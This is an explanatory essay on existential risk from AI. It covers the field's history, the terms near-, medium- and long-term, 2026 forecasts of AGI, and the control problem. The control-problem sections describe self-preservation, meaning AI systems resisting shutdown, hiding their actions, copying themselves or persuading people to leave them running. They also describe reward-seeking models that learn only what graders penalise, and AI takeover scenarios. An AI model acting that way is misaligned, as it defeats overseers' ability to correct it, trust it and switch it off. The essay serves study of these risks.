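# Long-term and medium-term risks from advanced AI: the control problem, malicious use and AI's effects on society

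## How research on existential risk from AI widened beyond the control problem

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI leads to human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People worried about this long before anyone could build a dangerous machine, and for decades they worried mostly that a machine more intelligent than its makers would escape their control. Since about 2014, researchers have paid growing attention to other ways AI could lead to disaster. People might deliberately use AI to do enormous harm. AI might also change economies, governments and relations between states in ways that end in disaster, even if it stays under human control and nobody intends that outcome.

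The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general term its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second condition, a worldwide tyranny could qualify without killing everyone, as long as it never ended. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

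A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm, which humanity might survive and recover from. Authors disagree about how much harm counts as serious. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, collects several definitions. The most concrete requires the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or comparable damage.

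Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. The control problem is how to ensure that an AI more capable than its makers does what they intend and remains open to correction. Malicious use is the intentional use of AI by people to cause harm. Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives, power and institutions, or how these shape AI, rather than from one actor's malice or one system's failure. For example, two companies might each cut short their safety tests for fear of falling behind the other.

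### From the last invention to AI governance

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the central idea in the mid-1960s. A machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines, so it could design a better one. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Good's argument already raised the control problem, because it included the condition, quoted in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

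Irving John Good still wanted the machine built because, as he wrote in a line from his paper quoted on organism.earth, human survival depends on building it early. Later writers disagreed about the prospect. In 1993 the science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, and raised the possibility of human extinction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected the same event in 2045 and looked forward to it.

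Formal work on the problem began around 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its first mission was to build safe advanced AI. Yudkowsky seems to have believed then that people could control a superintelligence if they made it "Friendly", meaning benevolent and on the whole beneficial to humanity. Some years later, the institute turned from building such a system to studying its dangers. Bostrom expressed a similar hope in his 2002 paper. He listed superintelligence among the gravest risks but also argued for developing it early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which the world is vulnerable to other dangerous technologies.

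This hope helps explain why research focused on the control problem for so long. If a well-designed superintelligence would deal with the other dangers, then designing it well matters most. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and over the next decade a small group of writers worked out why a very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments together, and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk helped them reach a wide audience.

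Meanwhile the technology had changed. Neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples, were decades old, but by 2012 hardware was fast enough to train large ones. Within a few years they could recognise images, play most Atari games at human level and beat a world champion at Go. From 1960 to about 2010, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled roughly every two years. The doubling time then fell to about six months, and after 2015 it settled at about ten months. Language models came next, and a single model could write essays, answer questions and produce code. People who studied AI risk now had real systems to experiment on and a better idea of what advanced AI might look like.

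Burden et al. describe what followed as a period of scrutiny, in which researchers questioned the earlier argument's assumptions, such as a sudden leap in capability. Social and political scientists joined in, and AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that might steer the technology, grew into a field. Some researchers wanted policies to deal with misaligned AI. Others had come to think that technical errors in building AI were only one source of risk. They pointed to catastrophic misuse, to nuclear instability as AI changes sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons, and to a decline in humanity's ability to deliberate competently about its other problems. A survey of prominent researchers found considerable disagreement about which scenarios were most likely, and most respondents were very unsure of their own estimates.

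### Three waves of existential risk studies

Beard and Torres place this history within that of research on existential risks of every kind, from asteroids to pandemics. Their chapter, which first circulated in 2020, divides that research into three "waves", each with its own values and methods.

The first wave starts with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Its values came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and from total utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that most increases total well-being, including that of people who do not exist yet. On these views, an existential catastrophe is terrible mainly because it would prevent an immense future. The first wave's method, which Beard and Torres call "etiological", was to sort risks by their main cause, trace the chain of events from cause to catastrophe, and look for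 a link to break.

The second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 and tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It ranks problems by how important, neglected and tractable they are. According to Beard and Torres, the control problem ranked highly because effective altruists thought that few people were working on it and that extra effort might achieve something, not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. The movement also brought in money, which helped to found several research centres and keep older ones going.

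Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy brought about the third wave. They doubted that a chain of causes was the best way to explain how a catastrophe happens. That approach works well enough when only a few paths lead to disaster and each is simple enough to model, but few of the paths that worried them were simple. Disaster researchers distinguish a hazard, such as an eruption or a virus, from the vulnerability of whatever it strikes and from the exposure that connects the two. In 2018 a group at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk proposed that a global catastrophe requires a threat that pushes some critical system past its safe limits, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain either. A regional famine, for example, threatens humanity only if something spreads the damage beyond the region.

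The same shock can be a nuisance or a catastrophe, depending on how vulnerable the system it hits is. Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, gives volcanoes and asteroids as examples, since the design of critical infrastructure makes both far more dangerous than they need to be. The legal scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas go further and argue that a weak enough system could fail under a small shock. Removing one hazard but leaving the weakness in place may only make people feel safer, because the next hazard will hit the same weakness. With AI, a focus on vulnerability draws attention to the institutions where an AI system is deployed as well as to the system itself.

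The scheme calls for some caution because Beard and Torres place themselves "squarely" in the third wave, and so describe their predecessors from the standpoint of people who think they have moved on. They also say that the waves are not cohesive schools, that none has replaced another and that many scholars have passed between them. Beard later conceded that others tell the field's history differently.

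### Did the earlier waves look only at AGI?

Beard and Torres write in their chapter that earlier waves of existential risk research "tended to focus exclusively on the most dramatic 'long-term' risks" of AGI, such as the control problem. Recently, they continue, researchers have "also uncovered" a range of "medium-term" risks, including malicious use, which stem from the interaction between increasingly powerful AI systems and society. They mention the control problem only as an example, so their criticism is of a broader tendency among earlier researchers to focus on AGI and its distant consequences when they wrote about AI.

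The footnote to this passage cites only Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), which is a poor fit. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* examines how researchers use the terms "near-term" and "long-term" and breaks the distinction into four dimensions. It uses "medium-term" impacts to mean what different sectors might look like in five to ten years if current trends in AI continue. It does not discuss malicious use, and it classifies race dynamics and power relations, which clearly concern AI's interaction with society, as long-term issues. The paper does support the more modest point that dividing everything into near-term and long-term may have led researchers to neglect the impacts in between.

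Reading the earlier work is a better test. Beard and Torres themselves credit Bostrom's 2002 paper with founding the first wave, and it lists many ways humanity's prospects could end. The following entries bear on the question.

| Entry in Bostrom's list | What goes wrong | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Someone malicious releases tiny self-replicating robots that destroy the biosphere, or states that have the technology race to arm and go to war | None |
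| Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind | Superintelligence |
| Genetically engineered biological agent | A "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" creates a doomsday virus | None |
| Misguided world government | A global regime makes itself safe from revolt, through advanced surveillance or mind control, and halts progress for good | None |
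| Repressive totalitarian global regime | A small group controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals and imposes its own values on the world | Superintelligence |
| Erosion of core values | Competition favours minds that waste nothing on play or other unproductive pursuits | Machine intelligences, and human minds transferred to computers |

Misuse was hardly an afterthought. Bostrom ranked the sudden disasters roughly by how likely each was to cause extinction, with the warning that the order was mainly a basis for discussion, and deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. Arms races and surveillance states are on the list as well. (Bostrom also recommended surveillance, as a technology worth pursuing vigorously because it would make necessary regulation easier to enforce.)

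Two of the AI entries on the list do not involve a machine escaping control. In the totalitarian case, the superintelligence does exactly what its owners want, and the danger comes from who owns it. In the last case, nobody intends the outcome and no system malfunctions, which is very close to the definition of structural risk. Both cases, though, arise only after superintelligence or something like it exists. The misuse entries involve nanotechnology and genetic engineering, and no entry describes a person using a moderately capable AI system to do harm.

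Beard and Torres also write that the 2002 paper attended "almost exclusively" to dangerous technologies at the expense of the agents who might use them. This related criticism is harder to defend, because the paper's top entry is about a malicious user and it goes on to discuss rogue nations, hate groups and lone psychopaths. It would be fairer to say that Bostrom named these agents without studying them. In later work on "agential risk", Torres studied who would destroy the world if they could, and why.

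Martin Rees, the British cosmologist, gave such people more prominence. The *Preface* to Rees's 2003 book on the century's dangers warns of "malign actions by embittered loners and dissident groups" and of disastrous accidents, including a devastating software error. Rees was worried about new technology in general, and Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, wrote that April that it might threaten civilisation. Rees was sceptical about AGI, and the book placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the "visionary fringe", or beyond it. Rees's warnings therefore show that misuse of technology was a familiar worry by 2003, but not whether misuse of AI was. Beard and Torres count Rees mainly among the forerunners of the field, and they credit the same book with the distinction between "terror" and "error".

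*Superintelligence* is a closer case because its subject is AI. It has a section on the dangers of a race, and *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to that part of the book, summarises the mechanism. If several projects are close to success and the first to succeed stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration would ease the pressure, slow progress and lead to a more equitable outcome. The race is a structural risk by any reasonable definition, because no one involved is malicious, but it causes harm by making the control problem harder to solve in time.

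The next step, to race dynamics and power relations, came largely from the same circles. On these topics, Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2018 research agenda on AI governance from Bostrom's institute and a 2016 essay from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. In Beard and Torres's scheme, these groups are central to the first and second waves.

"Exclusively" is therefore accurate about the early work's time horizon but not about the range of risks it covered. Beard and Torres are right to the extent that the dangers Bostrom attributed to AI in 2002 all depended on superintelligence or on minds that run on computers. But the literature had included races, oppressive regimes and the slow erosion of values since the first wave's founding paper. Burden et al. are more accurate in saying that the work of those years focused "primarily" on the difficulty of specifying goals and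 predicting what a superintelligence would do. "Uncovered" is also too strong, because the early writers already knew about both malicious use and AI. Later research added sustained work on the two together, in systems well short of AGI and still under human direction.

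## What "near-term", "medium-term" and "long-term" measure

Researchers usually call the control problem a "long-term" risk of AI, and malicious use and structural risk "medium-term" ones. These terms often refer to how capable an AI system is, or how certain it is that anyone can build such a system, although they sound like predictions about dates. This caused only modest confusion while most forecasts put AGI decades away, because a distant date, great capability and deep uncertainty then went together. Some forecasters now expect AGI within a few years, so the meanings no longer coincide.

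### Six scales behind three words

*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) separates six scales on which AI can be near-term or long-term: date, feasibility (how hard the AI is to build), certainty (how clear it is that anyone can build it), capability, impact on society, and urgency. Near-term AI is generally the easiest to build, the most certain, the least capable, the mildest in its effects and the most urgent to deal with. Long-term AI is the opposite, and medium-term AI falls in between.

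People on different sides of the debate tend to use different scales. Baum calls people who want to focus on existing AI "presentists", and those who worry more about radically more powerful AI "futurists". The computer scientist Andrew Ng, a presentist, compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which is a point about feasibility. The legal scholar Ryan Calo stressed how urgent AI's present problems are. Futurists like to quote I. J. Good's remark about the last invention, which concerns capability and impact.

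People using different scales can end up answering claims their opponents did not make. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which few experts expected superintelligence within 25 years. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume superintelligence was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and tractable it was to start work on the problem then, which a survey about dates could not settle.

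Baum defines near-term AI by its feasibility and long-term AI by its capability. Near-term AI already exists, or developers are actively working on it and have a clear path to building and deploying it without a major research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Baum considered defining long-term AI by its large and transformative effects instead, which would have included narrow systems that put millions of people out of work, but the AI of 2020 arguably met that definition already.

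### A middle range under human control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), a group at UCLA's law school, saw a large body of research on immediate concerns, such as biased algorithms and liability for self-driving cars, and a smaller one on existential risk from superintelligence. Few people were studying the medium term between these two.

One definition of the medium term is based on how widely and deeply society uses AI. Most present systems are used within decisions that a person or organisation already makes, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a bank's choice of borrowers. In the medium term, AI might do a familiar job on such a scale that the people who used to decide lose their power. It might also take charge of outcomes that no single actor decides today. In a market economy, for example, millions of separate choices determine what is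 produced, and an AI system might coordinate far more of that production than any one company does now. AI might also do things that nobody does at present.

Parson and colleagues separate the medium term from the long term by human control. Medium-term AI "is not self-directed or independently volitional", and people still largely develop and deploy it. They concede that it may be unclear how much control people have in practice in a given case. This definition best fits the "medium-term" risks that Beard and Torres had in mind, because a person who misuses AI and a company that races its rivals both still direct their systems.

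Baum objects to it because AI already works on a large scale, so greater scale may not mark a clear boundary with the near term. Baum also argues that AI at or above human level need not escape human control, which is why people study how to control it.

The objection about control matters more for existential risk. Suppose developers solve the control problem and build a superintelligence that does exactly what they want. This would seem to be medium-term AI under Parson and colleagues' definition. The tyranny on Bostrom's list, whose rulers own an obedient superintelligence, would then be in the same category as a welfare office that uses software to assess claims. Being under human control and being less capable than AGI are separate conditions, and anyone who uses the term "medium-term AI" should say which one they mean.

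### Capabilities on one axis, impacts on the other

Prunkl and Whittlestone trace the confusion to four dimensions. *Capabilities* concerns whether a researcher studies present AI or much more advanced systems, and *impacts* concerns whether the effects in question come soon or far in the future. "Long-term" can reasonably refer to either, since both involve time. *Certainty* is how well anyone understands a problem, and *extremity* is how large its effects could be. These describe a researcher's motives more than a period of time. They also conflict, since a researcher who wants to work on the most extreme dangers will usually have to accept more speculation.

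Prunkl and Whittlestone then plot capabilities against impacts. AI becomes more advanced from left to right, and its effects reach further into the future from bottom to top. Here is how four examples would fall on the plot:

- A present-day route-finding app sends thousands of drivers into the same traffic jam. The jam is gone by the evening, so this belongs at the bottom left.
- A biased program helps to decide which prisoners get parole. It is no more advanced than the app, but if courts rely on it for years, it could deepen an inequality that outlasts the program itself. This belongs at the top left.
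- An AGI that runs a stock exchange makes a mistake and halts trading for a day. The system is very advanced and the effects are brief, so this belongs at the bottom right.
- A superintelligence escapes human control for good, which belongs at the top right.

The parole program and the stock exchange don't fit well on a single line from near-term to long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own research on the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, which they thought others had neglected. They wondered, for example, whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

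For existential risk, the vertical axis is in one way more important, because an existential catastrophe must be permanent, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require the technology behind it to have any particular level of capability. In principle, then, AI well short of AGI could help to cause one. The harm must also be drastic, however, and a plot of capabilities against impacts doesn't show how extreme the harm is. A parole system could entrench an injustice for a century without threatening humanity's potential. Placing an example on the plot also takes some guesswork. Whether the parole system's effects last depends on whether courts notice its bias and replace it, and Prunkl and Whittlestone admit that their plot cannot be used to answer such questions.

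### The "dead zone" between the camps

Baum hoped that the medium term might give presentists and futurists something to agree on. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that AI and the social issues it raises are important from both points of view during some intermediate period. The hypothesis could easily be false, as the medium term might instead be a "dead zone" that is too hard to foresee for presentists to care about and too insignificant to interest futurists.

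Which of these is right depends mostly on whether today's techniques and disputes persist until someone builds AGI. If they do, both presentists and futurists have reason to care about the years in between. Baum's example is autonomous weapons. People already argue about whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian. Present systems cannot do this adequately, but medium-term ones might, so presentists who care about the issue should be interested in them. Futurists also have a reason to be interested, because the same weapons might feed an arms race towards AGI.

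The strongest support for the hypothesis is that institutions can last for decades. The UN Security Council still has the permanent members it had after the Second World War, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has existed since 1988. A body that governments set up to deal with today's AI might well still exist when AGI arrives.

A dead zone becomes more likely the longer AGI takes. If AGI were 500 years away, there would be a long period in which today's concerns had faded and AGI was still remote. But even a long wait might not produce a dead zone if AI needed only one more breakthrough, which took decades to find, while everything else stayed much the same.

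In 2020, Baum could not say whether research towards AGI would be profitable along the way, which would tie the near term closely to the long term. It now appears to be. Anthropic sells its Claude models and also uses them to build their successors. By August 2026, Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures cited by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The technology has been continuous enough to give the hypothesis more support than Baum could find. It is still unclear whether actual presentists and futurists would agree, because Baum reasoned from what each side values and did not survey them.

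### Old software in a bomber, and AGI in 2028

Military technology can stay in use for decades. In 2016, US government auditors found that some nuclear weapon systems still used 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. The B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s, and the US Air Force plans to fly it through the 2050s. Baum imagines that the air force fits the bomber with current AI and leaves it there until the aircraft retires. Near-term AI would then still be in use in the 2050s, well beyond the 25 years that Etzioni treated as the foreseeable future.

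Now suppose that a company builds AGI in 2028. The table places both cases on Baum's six scales.

| Scale | Today's AI, still in a bomber in the 2050s | AGI in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Near-term when installed, long-term by the end of its use | Near-term |
| Feasibility | Near-term, because it already exists | Near-term if developers have a clear path to it |
| Certainty | Near-term | In dispute until it happens |
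| Capability | Near-term | Long-term |
| Impact | Mild, unless an error causes a disaster | Potentially extreme, so long-term |
| Urgency | Low, if engineers can replace it later | Very high, so near-term |

Baum's definitions can handle the awkward case of the bomber, whose software is near-term AI that has been in use for a long time. An early AGI is a bigger problem for them. If developers already have a clear path to AGI, the system they are building is near-term by feasibility and long-term by capability, which leaves no medium term in between. Baum recognized this possibility, since a few estimates at the time put AGI very early. Baum also meant the labels to shift over time and fixed them only from the standpoint of 2019 and 2020.

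### When forecasters expect AGI

Several well-known forecasts from November 2026 put AGI or something beyond it very close. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, opened that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control Earth, and that nobody, including the US president, would be able to stop them. Christiano put the chance of this at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

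Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, after three months in which this view changed a great deal, Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Much of the reason was mathematics, where AI had gone in about three years from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems with a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, which it can test by experiment. If progress in AI also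 depends on judgements that no quick experiment can check, success in mathematics is weaker evidence for Patel's forecast.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates at almost the same time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

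A report from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, did most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. In August, their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They deserve credit for publishing the miss, which also shows how sensitive their dates are to a single estimate. That estimate is uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

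In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a later median date for full automation, 2040. The main disagreement is over a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which better AI finds ways to get more out of a fixed stock of computer chips and data, which produces still better AI, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%.

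A larger group gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The survey's bar for AGI was high. A system had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

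If so, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. People often quote such dates without the condition. Treated as one person's forecast, the experts' combined answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

These dates may be too late. The survey closed about six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI could complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported that one Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads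 of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. That is a good reason to lean towards earlier dates than the panel's. It is weaker evidence for 2027, because people who underestimated recent progress could still be right that the remaining obstacles to AGI are harder.

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. The superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research, for example, while "full automation" seems to include physical work, which the panel's definition of AGI leaves out. But Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree widely about the same event, and so do the people surveyed for *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). In that survey, 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff know the technology better, but people who expect less from AI are also less likely to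 work there.

### What stays fixed when the dates move

The earliest of these forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and Christiano makes the same assumption in his one-in-three estimate. When AGI arrives therefore depends partly on what companies and governments choose to do. Because their response to a risk can change the date, a date is a poor way to define the risk.

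The capability that a risk requires does not depend on the date. To take over, an AI system must be able to defeat the people who try to stop it, whether in 2027 or 2060. A terrorist who wants help with a virus needs a system that knows enough biology and will cooperate, and that system may be much less capable. The causal path does not depend on the date either, and risks with different causal paths could all occur in the same year. In a takeover, the AI system acts against the people who built it. In the terrorist's case, a person intends the harm and uses the system as a tool. When two companies cut their safety tests because each fears the other, nobody intends any harm.

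The risks could arrive in a different order from the one their labels suggest. If AGI arrives in 2027, the long-term problem of control will become critical before most medium-term changes are complete. An inequality that takes two generations to become permanent, for example, would still be in its early stages.

Early AGI also weakens a common argument for studying the medium term. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can rarely predict a technology's effects while it is young, and once the effects are obvious it is often too late to change it. The paper recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, where present trends are still some guide and the effects have not yet set in. From 2026, that means 2031 to 2041. If the panel's median of 2050 is right, this whole period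 comes before AGI and the advice is sound. If Erdil's median of 2040 is right, full automation would arrive just before the period ends. But if Patel is right, superintelligence will arrive before 2031, and today's trends will be little help in predicting the decade that follows.

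## The control problem: why advanced AI might escape human control

The control problem is how to make an AI more capable than its makers do what they intend, and how to ensure they can change it or turn it off when it doesn't. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called a system "corrigible" if it leaves its makers able to correct it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four requirements. The system must tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button with a loose wire. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

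In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided the responses into two kinds. "Capability control" limits what a system can do. Developers might run it on computers with no internet connection, or install tripwires that shut it down if it behaves oddly. "Motivation selection" shapes the system's goals so that it would do no harm even if it could. A laboratory looking for new antibiotics might isolate its AI and accept only drawings of molecules from it, or it might try to build an AI with the goal of keeping patients alive.

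The sealed system is less useful, and somebody still has to act on the drawings, which could contain a danger that no chemist would spot. Bostrom therefore saw capability control as a temporary aid and thought that safety would eventually have to depend mainly on the system's motivations. But developers who rely on motivation alone have no other safeguard if they get it wrong. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) also considers controlling a system's circumstances, since flawed goals may do no harm if the system never encounters situations where the flaws matter.

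### The argument in five premises

The classic argument that people might lose control runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can become far more capable than people.
2. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal.
3. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and acquiring resources.
4. Training does not reliably give a system the goals that its developers intend.
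5. A capable enough system with the wrong goals could stop people from correcting it.

If all five premises are true, developers who build such a system could permanently lose control of it. The premises are all uncertain, but none is absurd.

Carlsmith gives physical reasons to think that human ability is far below what is possible. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second. Machines do not share these limits. A modern computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, although a faster clock speed does not by itself make a system more intelligent. Developers can also copy and edit an AI system far more easily than anyone can copy or edit a brain.

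Some writers also argue by analogy that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be cautious about building something more intelligent still. Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but sees many flaws in it. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will decide much about how they build and train AI.

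In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano challenged the idea, common in early arguments, that one project would leap from modest ability to superintelligence before anyone could react. He expected that before anyone built an extremely powerful AI, someone would build a slightly less powerful one, which would already be changing the world. People would then face milder versions of the control problem first and could learn from them.

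This is a good objection to the idea of a sudden leap, but it is less reassuring than it seems. By Christiano's definition, progress is "slow" if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even "slow" progress would be faster than any institution has ever had to cope with. Lessons from weak systems also help only if stronger ones fail in similar ways. Carlsmith's version of the argument does not depend on a sudden leap, and Christiano's own estimate of the risk of takeover is now far higher than most people's.

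### Intelligence without good intentions

According to the second premise, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, a system would not become kind simply by becoming more intelligent. For example, a doctor and a poisoner may have the same knowledge of pharmacology but use it for different purposes.

The standard example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might begin by running a factory well. Later it would notice that human bodies, cities and the rest of the planet contain material for more paperclips. It would understand that its makers never wanted this, but their wishes would matter to it only for predicting whether they might get in the way.

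The thesis shows only that such a mind is possible, and critics doubt that real systems have goals in the required sense. A language model that translates a menu is not trying to bring about some state of the world next year. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* presents a framework for predicting what training will produce. It treats a "motivation" as a description of how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, so even putting a closing bracket after an opening one can count. A system with only motivations of this kind would not seek control of the world.

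The usual reply is that customers who want a business run or a month of research done will pay more for a system that makes and carries out plans than for one that answers questions. Carlsmith therefore does not assume that an AI maximises a single quantity. He assumes only that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world that includes what it could gain from power over people. Since 2021, companies have moved firmly towards building systems that plan and act, and Anthropic's Claude now leads a good part of the company's own research. Even so, an agent that pursues an objective for a week and then stops is much less worrying than one that has the same aim in every task, and the critics are right that the first does not imply the second.

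### Most possible aeroplanes have open windows

The third premise, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, because those things are useful for almost any purpose. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it has no fear of death. Money, raw materials and computing power would help the paperclip maker as much as a system whose goal was to cure malaria.

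Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned this reasoning in a 2020 interview. Suppose each of an aeroplane's 100 windows could be open or shut. Of the more than 10³⁰ possible arrangements, only one has them all shut. Most possible aeroplanes would therefore fly with open windows, but passengers need not worry, because engineers do not pick designs at random. Similarly, even if most possible goals would lead a superintelligence to seize resources, that may be very weak evidence about the goals engineers will actually build.

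Thorstad finds another gap in the argument. A real system may have many goals, and survival could serve one of them without serving them all. A system that also gives weight to human preferences has a reason to shut down when people ask. The objection is stronger when resisting shutdown would mean killing everyone, because that would defeat a great many goals, including any that depend on satisfying customers. Anyone who predicts that a system would resist even then has to assume that it gives human welfare no weight, or that its other goals outweigh the catastrophe.

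Both objections show that a claim about most possible goals doesn't establish that a particular system is probably dangerous, but they don't show that the danger is small. Engineers shut aeroplane windows because they can see them and know what happens if one is open at 10,000 metres. They can't inspect a neural network's goals in the same way, so the aeroplane comparison is reassuring only to the extent that training works.

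### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of modern AI do not write a goal into the program, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour on the training tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two well-known cases. A game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead. A program that seemed to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

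Developers can often fix mistakes like these. If they move the coin around during training, running to the right no longer reliably earns a reward. Most AI assistants also do roughly what people ask most of the time, which would be surprising if training produced goals more or less at random.

A model may also learn to pursue the grader's approval itself, which Højmark and colleagues call "reward-seeking", and this mistake is much harder to fix in the same way. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeker behaves just like a well-intentioned model and gets the same scores. More varied training does not separate the two, because the reward-seeker works out what each new grader rewards. Training against its bad behaviour may teach it only when the grader penalises that behaviour.

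Reward-seeking isn't inevitable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motives that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it is no longer disobedient. Højmark and colleagues think this helps only partly.

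### The trouble with an off switch

A capable AI with the wrong goals might hide what it was doing, copy itself to other computers or persuade someone to leave it running. Ordinary accidents don't resist control in this way. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but, as Carlsmith observes, it isn't trying to spread. The natural answer is to build in an off switch and make sure the system accepts being switched off.

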